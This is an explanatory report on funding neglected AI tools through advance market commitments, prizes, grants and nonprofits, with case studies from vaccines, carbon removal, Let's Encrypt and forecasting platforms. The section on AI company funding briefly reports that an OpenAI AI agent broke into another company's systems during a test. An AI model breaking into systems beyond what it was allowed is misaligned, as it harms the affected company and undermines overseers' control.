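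Kremer and colleagues suggest guarding against useless products by having the countries that use a vaccine pay part of the price. If those countries won't pay even a small share, the donors keep their money. This safeguard matters less for a nearly finished product, because its strengths and weaknesses are easier to see.

A promise to buy a distant product could achieve more, because it might start research as well as speed up delivery, but it has fewer political supporters. A company with a nearly finished product has a strong reason to lobby for a commitment, and may try to shape the specification to exclude rivals. A politician who wants a success before leaving office also favors products that are close to ready. Kremer and colleagues therefore suggest launching several commitments together, so that quick successes help maintain support for the slower ones.

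If Forethought is right that developers could already build many of the neglected AI tools, those tools are closer to a vaccine in late trials than to a malaria vaccine in 2004, which was still years from use. A device that two hostile states would both trust is further away.

Through Operation Warp Speed, the American government ordered COVID-19 vaccines in advance. Its orders came to $29.2 billion, including about $2 billion for 100 million doses from Pfizer if its vaccine worked. The first vaccines received emergency authorisation in December 2020, seven months after the programme began. But the pandemic had already created strong demand for vaccines, and governments had funded the underlying science for decades. Warp Speed also paid some companies directly for trials and factories. The programme shows that push and pull funding can work very well together, but not how much the promise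 to buy would have achieved alone.

### Frontier's orders for carbon removal

Carbon removal takes carbon dioxide out of the air and stores it. The result is a public good, so carbon removal, like many existential-security tools, has too few customers. In 2022, a group of corporate buyers called Frontier tried to fix this by promising to buy $1 billion of carbon removal by 2030. Frontier's *$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth* (2026) announced more money from buyers including Google, Stripe and Anthropic, which brought the total to $1.8 billion.

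The vaccine donors offered a fixed price to anyone who met a standard. Frontier has instead examined more than 500 companies and negotiates with the ones it finds most promising. This lets it support technologies that nobody could have specified in 2022, but it has to pick winners, which a pure advance market commitment avoids. Frontier also pays for a small part of its orders in advance, so some of its money works more like a grant.

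By October 2026, Frontier had contracts for 1,835,427 tons, worth $679 million, or about $370 a ton. Frontier's *Progress* lists 91,837 tons as delivered, 5% of the total. More than two-thirds of the delivered tons had arrived since November 2025, so deliveries are speeding up, but Frontier warns that some tons may arrive late or never.

The gap is even wider across the whole market. Rink (2026) estimates in *Durable CDR Market Update* that suppliers of long-lasting carbon removal have delivered only about 3% of the tons that customers have ordered. The share rises to 13% without Microsoft and Frontier, which mostly sign long-term contracts. Suppliers need years to build large plants, so a low share is not in itself a sign of failure, but it does make orders a poor measure of success.

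Frontier reports that the industry has grown from about a dozen companies in 2022 to hundreds. Frontier isn't responsible for all of this growth, because Microsoft had ordered 36.4 million tons by April 2026, about 20 times as many as Frontier. Microsoft accounted for 78.5% of the tons in disclosed purchases, according to Rink.

That month, several news outlets reported that Microsoft was pausing its purchases. The company replied that it had only adjusted their pace, according to S&P Global's *CDR buying not ended; removals 'one piece' of decarbonization* (2026). Microsoft signed some further deals, including one for almost 37,000 tons from the Indian company Alt Carbon (Servan, *Un accord symbolique pour Microsoft dans la course au climat*, 2026). But its purchases had fallen by 80% from the same period a year earlier, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Loupia's *Microsoft investit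 davantage dans une IA polluante et réduit de 80 %* (2026). Between April and June, Microsoft spent $41 billion on AI infrastructure.

Microsoft had never promised the industry to keep buying at the same rate. Renard Siew, a sustainability executive at an energy company, told S&P Global that deals already signed or well advanced had mostly gone ahead. Suppliers with contracts therefore seem to have kept their customers, while those still hoping for a contract had to look for other buyers.

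AI companies may likewise say that they would welcome a tool for checking one another's safety commitments, but a statement of interest doesn't give a developer money to pay engineers. Even with a formal promise, doubt about whether the funder will pay raises the amount it has to promise. If the developer in the earlier example thinks there is only a 70% chance of payment, the funder has to promise $50 million instead of $35 million. The funder could remove much of that doubt by putting the money in a separate account at the start.

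Even a reliable buyer eventually stops buying, and the product then needs other buyers. Frontier expects carbon removal on a useful scale to cost hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so each of its new deals must have a plausible route to long-term demand, such as government purchases or regulation. A software tool costs far less to maintain, but somebody still has to pay for that maintenance after the commitment ends.

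### Britain's £50 million proposal

The 2024 proposal by Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways would have brought pull funding to AI assurance. The British government would first study whether prizes, advance market commitments or similar payments best suited each technology, then spend an initial £50 million on them. Private donors would add to this, for instance by putting at least £500,000 towards a £1 million prize.

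One example is a £10 million prize for ways to prove something about an AI model without revealing private information. A developer might prove that it had built the model with certain safeguards, or that the training data contained nothing sensitive. Two rival laboratories could use the same technique to check each other. If a team has a 40% chance of winning the prize and expects no other revenue, it can justify spending at most £4 million on the attempt.

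Teams may spend more than this if they expect other customers or value the prestige. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways cite NASA's Lunar Lander Challenge, which awarded $2 million in prizes and led to $20 million of investment. The example is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much investors would have spent without the prizes.

The government does not appear to have taken up the idea. Its £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund supports research, pilot projects and prototypes, according to OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026). The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) leads a new Centre for AI Measurement, which it calls a "cornerstone" of the fund. DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026) shows that NPL received a four-year contract worth £10.5 million before tax, without a competition. The listed targets include at least three research outputs a year and at least three joint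 projects or industry events. NPL could meet those targets without producing a test that anyone uses, whereas a prize would pay nothing until a test worked.

Britain has adopted an advance market commitment for AI chips. The start-up Lumai welcomed the original £100 million plan in *UK Government backing marks a pivotal moment for next-generation AI hardware* (2025). By June 2026 the sum had grown to £150 million, according to the UK Government's *A decisive shift to power British AI*. The money will buy new chips for inference, which means running trained AI models. The chips must outperform the best existing hardware, and the government expects them to enter service in early 2028.

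Chips suit a promise to buy because engineers can measure their speed and power consumption. But they are hardly neglected. Two of the British chip start-ups that the government praised, Fractile and Olix, had already raised about $440 million between them. The government's choice is understandable because it wants a domestic chip industry for security and growth. The choice also fits Kremer and colleagues' expectation that politics will favour products already close to market.

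### A forecasting system

A forecasting system is among the easiest AI tools to test. If a funder wants better warnings of disease outbreaks, a judge could write 1,000 questions, collect each system's probabilities before anyone knows the answers, and later compare them with what happens.

The judge could then use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where an event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Exaggeration makes the average score worse. When the true chance is 80%, a forecast of 80% scores 0.16 on average, and one of 99% scores about 0.20.

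A badly designed prize could still encourage exaggeration. If only the best system wins, a developer might raise its 80% forecasts to 99% and hope to get lucky, because honest forecasts may not score well enough to win. Paying every developer whose system meets a set standard makes this less tempting. The judge should also retest the successful systems on new questions, since one of 100 mediocre systems could pass by chance.

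The test has to cover the questions the funder cares about. If developers can choose the questions, they will choose easy ones. Questions about the next year also can't show how well a system predicts dangers that are unprecedented or decades away.

Accuracy alone won't get people to use the system, as American intelligence agencies found with their own forecasting projects. A funder could therefore pay part of the money when the system passes and the rest as a top-up on subscriptions. A health ministry that has to pay a tenth of the subscription price has a reason to refuse a system its staff will ignore, so the developer has a reason to find out what the staff need. The funder should also check whether traders would pay for the same system anyway. If they would, the funder might only need to buy access for public bodies.

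### A verification device

In *AI safety prizes*, Delaney considers tools for verifying how people use computing power the most promising target, because funders can specify them in technical detail. A funder could make an advance market commitment for a set number of devices that restrict a data centre to inference, so that it can run existing AI models but not train new ones. The AI Futures Project, a research group, has argued for fitting such devices to existing data centres. A funder could also offer a smaller prize for a working prototype that meets targets for cost and quality.

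This is the AI product most like a vaccine. A factory has to make every device, so a duty to supply them would matter. The specification could set a maximum price, limit how much the device slows permitted work, and require it to detect attempts to train a model. Teams of attackers would then try to defeat it.

Surviving their attacks would not prove the device secure, because somebody might find a new method the following year. Choosing the attackers is also difficult, because a state that wants to be sure its rival can't cheat has a reason to report every flaw, while a state that hopes to cheat later has a reason to hide the flaws it finds. A funder could also hire independent teams and pay them a large reward for each flaw they report.

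The developer would have few other customers. In the earlier example, the commitment has to rise from $35 million to $50 million if other revenue falls to zero. Asking users to pay a share would not help before a treaty exists, because no state would have a reason to buy the devices. The funder would have to pay for a working product that might go unused. That could still be worthwhile if having a trusted device available made a treaty easier to negotiate, but the funder would give up the test that protects it from buying something nobody wants.

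### A deliberation tool

A funder could ask for a deliberation tool that increases agreement in a group by 8 points, about as much as the Habermas Machine did in its experiments. But a tool could reach that target by proposing statements that almost everyone would agree with, such as that the city should have good schools and safe streets, which wouldn't help the council decide whether to close a road.

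If the funder requires specific proposals, the developer might choose questions on which people already nearly agree, or make the tool better at pressuring the minority to give in. The funder could then let a judge choose the questions and require protection for minority views, but somebody would have to decide how much weight those views deserve. People who disagree about politics may disagree about that too, so measurement can't settle it.

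*Pulling on AI safety with money* makes a strong case for attracting ambitious people with large rewards, but warns that they will focus on whatever the funder specifies. This is harmless when the specification covers nearly everything the funder wants, as it might for a vaccine. But much of what makes deliberation good is hard to write into a contract, such as whether people understood their opponents or felt free to object. Alignment research has a similar problem, and *AI safety prizes* is pessimistic about specifying a solution in enough detail.

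Asking users to pay a share would help somewhat. A funder could add to what a city pays when it buys a deliberation tool and again when it renews the contract a year later. This would reward tools that officials find useful, but a mayor might renew because the tool tends to produce the answers the mayor prefers. The funder could instead promise to pay for features it can test, such as accurate translation, resistance to fake participants, and summaries that participants recognise as fair. For the parts it can't test, the funder would probably do better to give a grant to a team whose judgement it trusts.

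## Can nonprofit builders and donors supply what customers do not pay for?

A subscriber to a fact-checking service can't easily tell whether its staff spent five hours on a claim or five minutes. Suppose a careful service costs $8 a month per subscriber to run and is worth $10 to each of them, while a careless one costs $3 and is worth $4. If subscribers pay $10 because they believe the service is careful, its owner makes $2 a month from each of them if it is careful and $7 if it isn't. Subscribers who suspect this will pay only $4, so nobody can afford to sell the careful service, which costs $8 to run.

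The legal scholar Henry Hansmann called this problem contract failure in 1980 and used it to explain why many nonprofits exist. A nonprofit can earn a surplus but can't give it to the people who control it, so its managers have less to gain from cutting corners. Subscribers therefore have more reason to believe them and pay the $10. Hansmann applied the same reasoning to donations. Someone who gives $50 to a public radio station can't check whether the money paid for any extra broadcasting, and would worry more if the station had shareholders.

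Nursing homes are a common test of the theory, because residents and their relatives often find it hard to judge the care. In 2009, Comondore and colleagues reviewed 82 studies of nursing homes. All the statistically significant differences in quality favoured nonprofit homes in 40 studies and for-profit homes in three. The other studies gave less consistent results, so the legal form of a particular home is only a rough guide to its quality.

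A nonprofit can still serve private interests even though it has no owners. Its managers may want higher salaries or more influence, and a political campaigner could set up a nonprofit fact-checker to exploit people's trust in nonprofits. Even a trusted nonprofit faces the free-rider problem, because people can benefit from its work without helping to fund it.

### Should nonprofits build the tools or test them?

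Forethought applies similar reasoning to AI tools that help people work out what is true. The builders of such a tool make thousands of small decisions about its design, price and who can use it. If they want engagement, profit or political influence, they may make many of these decisions in their own favour. Forethought would therefore like organisations whose incentives match the public good to build these tools. They would also need a lot of money for computing power, and organisations with both the right incentives and enough money may be hard to find.

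As a compromise, it suggests that organisations with less money but better incentives publish evaluations of the tools that richer organisations build. This could cost much less than building a rival tool, and a company that expects a public evaluation has a reason to improve its product beforehand.

The grant-maker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, says in its *Request for Proposals* that it expects AI companies to fix errors that customers notice, such as invented court cases. It is less hopeful about subtler faults, such as a chatbot that is slightly too confident in all its answers. It wanted to fund tests of such faults and preferred projects that would put the results on a public website and keep adding new models. Full Fact's donor-funded benchmark of chatbots is a test of this kind.

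Evaluators have to be trusted too. If they publish all their questions, outsiders can repeat the test, but developers can also train their models on the answers. If they keep the questions secret, readers can't check the results themselves. An evaluator could publish last year's questions and keep this year's secret, which would let outsiders check its past work.

Testing won't get a tool built if no company wants to build it, such as an auditor for a treaty between rival states. Letting others build the tools is also risky. Forethought warns in a footnote that people who worry about the public trusting a bad tool might hold back from building one, and so give up the advantage of being first. If a less careful company then builds the tool everyone adopts, a poor score from a nonprofit may come too late to change users' habits.

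### What donors spend

Coefficient Giving planned to spend $8–10 million on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning. Typical grants would be between $100,000 and $1 million, and nonprofits would find it easier than companies to get funding. Applications closed in early February 2026. On 25 February, Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding down the fund responsible for these grants and expected to support fewer projects than planned. The fund has been inactive since 30 March, but Coefficient Giving still makes what it considers key forecasting grants through other programmes, including one on advanced AI.

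The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $34.33 million of grants in 2025, all from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. Five of the recipients work on forecasting, public participation or cooperation. A main panel of six people and two specialised panels of three assessed the applications.

| Recipient | Main interest | Recommended grant | Part recommended by the main panel |
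|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Public forecasts | $750,000 | $665,000 |
| AI & Democracy Foundation | Democratic decisions about AI | $195,000 | None |
| Sage Future | Forecasting and understanding AI | $170,000 | None |
| Meaning Alignment Institute | Aligning AI with what people value | $149,000 | None |
| Plurality Institute | Cooperation between people who differ | $100,000 | None |

Together the five groups received $1.36 million, about 4% of the total. These grants were for general support, so only some of the money will have paid for tools. SecureDNA, which screens DNA orders for dangerous sequences, received $1.5 million, more than all five combined. So donors also pay for a security tool when its customers have too little reason to, which leaves less money for tools that help people reason or agree.

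Smaller programmes help people start projects. The Future of Life Foundation's *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* offered researchers and builders $25,000 to $50,000 each for 12 weeks of pilot projects in epistemics and coordination in 2025. The foundation called it an incubator fellowship, so the pilots were meant to lead to something longer. Cosmos Institute's *AI x Truth-Seeking Grant Winners* describes a programme, run with a free-speech organisation, that gives grants of $1,000 to $10,000, which is enough for a prototype but wouldn't pay an engineer for long.

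Coefficient Giving's planned spending and the five grants in the table total between $9 million and $12 million. Investors put about a thousand times as much into cybersecurity start-ups in the first half of 2026. This total leaves out many grants whose amounts or purposes are unclear, but even if the true philanthropic total were five times as large, it would be only about half a per cent of the investment in cybersecurity start-ups.

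### The same few donors

A builder that depends on one donor can lose all its funding in one decision. Suppose a project needs one grant a year, and its only donor has a 70% chance of renewing each time. The project has about a 17% chance of lasting through five renewals (0.7^5). With two such donors, each able to pay the whole cost and deciding independently, the chance would rise to about 62% (0.91^5). It would stay close to 17% if both donors followed the same adviser.

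The Survival and Flourishing Fund has tried to bring in other donors. About $9.7 million of its 2025 recommendations were matching pledges, which pay out only if the recipient raises money elsewhere. None of the five organisations in the table received one. Four of them depended entirely on the two specialised panels, so a handful of people changing their minds could have left them with nothing.

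New funds don't always bring new donors. The Long-Term Future Fund, which had made many small grants for reducing risks from AI, is closing because its managers want to do other work. *Closing the LTFF* (2026) says much of the fund's remaining money will go through a new system called Lightcone Commons, with $15–25 million expected to be distributed in the first round and further rounds expected about every three months. This gives applicants another place to apply, and different evaluators may see merit in a project that others rejected. But two of the participating donors, Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, are not new, and Moskovitz's fortune is also the main source of Coefficient Giving's money.

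Lightcone Commons can also fund individuals and for-profit companies. This matters for early tools, whose builders may not yet have set up an organisation. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers found that such grants took a disproportionate amount of time and created legal risks for the charity that hosted the fund.

### Is money from AI companies changing this?

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit with a large stake in the company behind ChatGPT, has become the largest charity in the United States. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI Foundation becomes largest U.S. charity with $167 billion in assets* (2026) takes its $167 billion figure from a tax filing reported by the New York Times. 理财随手记's *OpenAI基金会资助两百多个组织，具体都投了啥项目？* (2026), an AI-generated article, puts the foundation's grants at about $41 million in 2025 and its new commitments at $1 billion over eight months of 2026. If that is right, the 2026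 commitments equal about 0.6% of its assets, so it could give far more.

Little of the money with a published purpose is for the neglected tools. Nearly all the 2025 grants went to 208 American nonprofits, which could spend them as they liked. In *Supporting Communities* (2026), the OpenAI Foundation announced another $50 million for 163 nonprofits, an average of about $307,000 each, to explore how AI could help with community services, the arts and local journalism. These grants are not mainly for building tools that other towns could use, though better local journalism does help people find out what is true. The foundation's AI resilience programme supports technical solutions for reducing AI's risks, which could include treaty verification or fact-checking as easily as security software.

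When AI companies have been more specific about what they fund, they have tended to choose security. In September 2026, OpenAI committed $1 billion to defending essential American services from cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). It is offering AI tools, training and technical help, so the sum isn't directly comparable with cash grants. The announcement came less than two months after one of OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's systems during a test, which gave OpenAI an extra reason to be seen helping. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, a joint fund of more than $10 million from AI companies and philanthropists, also favoured security in its most recent call for proposals, which covered cybersecurity, biosecurity and AI agents.

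Employees of AI companies may be a more promising source of funding. *Closing the LTFF* reports significant interest among funders in how to spend the billions of dollars that these employees could give. It argues that donors need people who notice important ideas others have missed more than they need extra hours spent reading applications. Epistemic and coordination tools could benefit from such people, because the field is small and a busy evaluator might easily overlook it. The founder of one nonprofit that builds these tools said in 2026 that money from Anthropic might change the situation, but that there was no sign of it yet.

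A nonprofit that tests chatbots may be as reluctant to criticise the company that made its largest donor rich as it would be to criticise developers whose fees it depended on. Most of the OpenAI Foundation's wealth is in OpenAI shares, so it also has a financial interest in the company's reputation. A donor could reduce this pressure by paying five years of funding upfront and giving up any say over what the nonprofit publishes.

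### What became of the projects

It is too early to judge the Future of Life Foundation's fellowship by how many people use its products. Someone involved told a reader of Forethought's newsletter that several of the 2025 projects were continuing, in several cases with the foundation's support, but was uncertain whether there would be more fellowships. Continuing for a few months after a fellowship is a good sign, but a project can do that on another grant without attracting any users.

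The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), a nonprofit, has a longer record, having spent about seven years building software for estimation and forecasting. One of its products, Guesstimate, is a spreadsheet in which a cell can hold a range of possible values instead of one number. A charity could enter a range for the cost of a vaccination and another for the number of children it will reach, and get a range for the total cost. Another product, Squiggle, is a small programming language for more complicated estimates.

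*QURI is moving into maintenance mode* (2026) announced that QURI would stop developing software and doing research. Its founder was leaving to work on AI safety at Google DeepMind and had felt constrained by the cost of computing power. QURI had also struggled to raise money, though it usually asked for much less than $1 million a year. Two large funders interested in its kind of work, the FTX Future Fund and Coefficient Giving's forecasting fund, had both closed fairly quickly.

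Selling the software to companies might have kept QURI growing, but its founder thought the market was small and that a large customer would probably want a different product. The founder also preferred to help researchers and nonprofits rather than make deals with big companies. Not pursuing corporate sales protected QURI's mission but left it dependent on donors.

QURI's most useful work should survive, because it has enough money to keep Guesstimate, Squiggle and a tool for reviewing written arguments running for at least four years with no full-time staff. It is closing two other forecasting products, which had already been broken for some time. If many people had needed them, somebody would probably have paid to fix them or at least complained loudly.

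### How Let's Encrypt reached millions of websites

Let's Encrypt shows how large a nonprofit tool can become. Browsers use certificates to check that they have reached the right website and to encrypt what the visitor sends. Before Let's Encrypt opened to the public in late 2015, website owners usually had to buy a certificate and install it by hand. Many small sites had none, so anyone on the same wireless network could read what their visitors typed.

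The nonprofit Internet Security Research Group made certificates free and automated the work through its service Let's Encrypt. When a website's server requests a certificate, Let's Encrypt requires it to complete a small task that only someone in control of the site could do, such as placing a particular file at a particular address. Let's Encrypt issues the certificate once it finds the file. The server's software repeats the process before the certificate expires, usually without the owner noticing.

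In mid-2017, Let's Encrypt served about 46 million websites with 11 full-time staff and a yearly budget of $2.61 million. By February 2020, it served about 192 million with 13 staff and a budget of $3.35 million. Its yearly cost per website fell from about 6 cents to less than 2. Over the same period, the share of web pages loaded over an encrypted connection rose from 58% to 81%.

Let's Encrypt wasn't responsible for all of that rise. Cloudflare began giving its customers free certificates in 2014, and Google's Chrome browser began labeling all unencrypted sites "not secure" in 2018. The market might have reached small websites eventually. But Let's Encrypt made encryption available to website owners regardless of which hosting company they used, and it published its method so that other certificate providers could use it.

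Let's Encrypt also avoided the usual problem of finding users. Hosting companies could switch on free certificates for all their customers at once, without visitors having to do anything. Browsers accepted the certificates from the start because an established provider had vouched for them. Mozilla, Cisco and a few other large sponsors were willing to pay for something everybody could use because they wanted a safer web for their own reasons.

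Most of this would be hard for a public fact-checker to copy. A computer can confirm in seconds that someone controls a website, and people with opposite politics will accept the answer. One reader of Forethought's article worried that even a perfectly fair reasoning tool would look left-wing to half the public and right-wing to the other half. The reader suggested building a separate AI model and publishing all its training data. Critics could then look for bias, but the model would cost far more than a website or an app.

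A tool that traces quotations to their sources and is built into the software journalists already write in has a better chance of following the same path, because an editor can check its answer by opening the original document.

### When customers arrive

Elicit, an AI tool that finds scientific papers and summarises their results, began at Ought, a nonprofit research laboratory, where donors paid for its early development. It became a separate company in 2023 and raised $9 million from investors that year, then another $22 million in 2025. Donations helped produce a tool that investors would support, so it could grow without competing with QURI for the same small grants.

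Elicit is now a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as the interests of shareholders. It can pay profits to its owners, so users no longer have the assurance that Hansmann described. They have to rely on the directors' judgement, competition from other tools, and their own ability to check its summaries against the papers.

Paying customers may also change what a tool is for. Ought wanted to help people use AI for open-ended thinking, including on questions whose answers are hard to check. A drug company will pay to review 500 clinical trials faster. Better software for that job could also help a government adviser, because both need accurate summaries. But the drug company's money gives Elicit little reason to help the adviser with a question that has no published trials.

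A donor that expects a tool to become a company could agree on conditions before funding it. The donor might require a free version for public bodies, or the right for others to use the original code if the company drops the features the donor cared about most. Strict conditions could put investors off, so they make most sense for the part of the tool that customers are least likely to pay for.

Metaculus is legally a company but is financed more like a charity. It became a public benefit corporation in 2022 and received $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy that year, then $750,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025. Kalshi's October 2026 funding round was more than 1,300 times as large as the 2025 grant. Metaculus also runs forecasting tournaments for organisations with particular questions, but grants have allowed it to ask about distant dangers that few people would bet on.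 If the grants stopped, it would have to find many more clients, and they would choose the questions.

### Have grants for forecasting been worth it?

A company finds out that people don't want its product when sales stop, but donors can keep an unwanted forecasting platform open for years without realizing it. The platform's users don't pay, and the people whose decisions it is supposed to improve may never visit it.

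*Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this has happened. Its author was the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold, a play-money betting site, for about a year. The post estimates that donors connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute received tens of millions, and Metaculus receives millions a year.

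The author expects so much spending on forecasting to have clearly improved some decisions. Other causes have results to show, such as the roughly 200,000 lives that the author credits to one malaria charity. At a common estimate of around $5,000 to save a life with mosquito nets, $100 million could have saved about 20,000 people. The author also thinks that donors should have hired forecasters to answer important questions instead of paying for platforms and software, and that investors would have built the platforms anyway. In the author's view, donors keep funding forecasting because it is fun and has become part of their culture.

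In a long reply, the chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute shared many of the author's concerns but maintained that the institute's work has informed some very important decisions. Much of the evidence is confidential, so the institute has shown it mainly to its funders. The chief executive also objected to the comparison with malaria, arguing that the institute is more like a think tank or public database, whose effects are also hard to measure. Governments and donors are spending billions on AI policy, so it seems reasonable to spend a very small part of that on finding out whose expectations about AI are accurate.

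Some economists expect AI to have modest effects in the near future, while some AI researchers expect enormous ones. The institute records both groups' forecasts and will be able to show which group was closer. No trader would pay much for this record, but a finance ministry could use it to decide whose advice to follow on unemployment. Donors are well placed to supply it, provided the ministry looks at it.

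The post's author answered that people whose jobs depend on forecasting will tend to overrate it. That is a reason for outsiders to check the evidence, but most of them can't because it is confidential. The funders who have seen it had already decided to pay for the work, so their approval is weaker support than an independent review would be. The chief executive also admits to real uncertainty about whether the research will have enough impact in future.

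A commenter on the same LessWrong post, *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, offers another defence of forecasting. Before the 2016 American election, prominent news outlets gave Hillary Clinton about a 99% chance of winning. The commenter says journalists now publish more reasonable odds, largely because they can cite prediction markets. If so, forecasting has improved public debate, but investors now finance the biggest of those markets, so the improvement is weak evidence that donors should keep funding forecasting.

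A researcher who runs a platform for predicting the results of social science studies suggested estimating the benefits directly. The researcher knows of organisations and governments that have some interest in forecasts and together spend more than $100 billion a year. If forecasts informed 1% of that spending and made it 10% more effective, the gain would be worth $100 million a year, as much as the post says donors have spent in total. If they informed 0.1% and made it 1% more effective, the gain would be only $1 million a year. Nobody in the discussion had measured the share informed or the improvement, and the researcher expected most of the interested organisations to do nothing substantial with the forecasts. The researcher knew of no randomised trial of whether forecasts improve such decisions, but was working on one.
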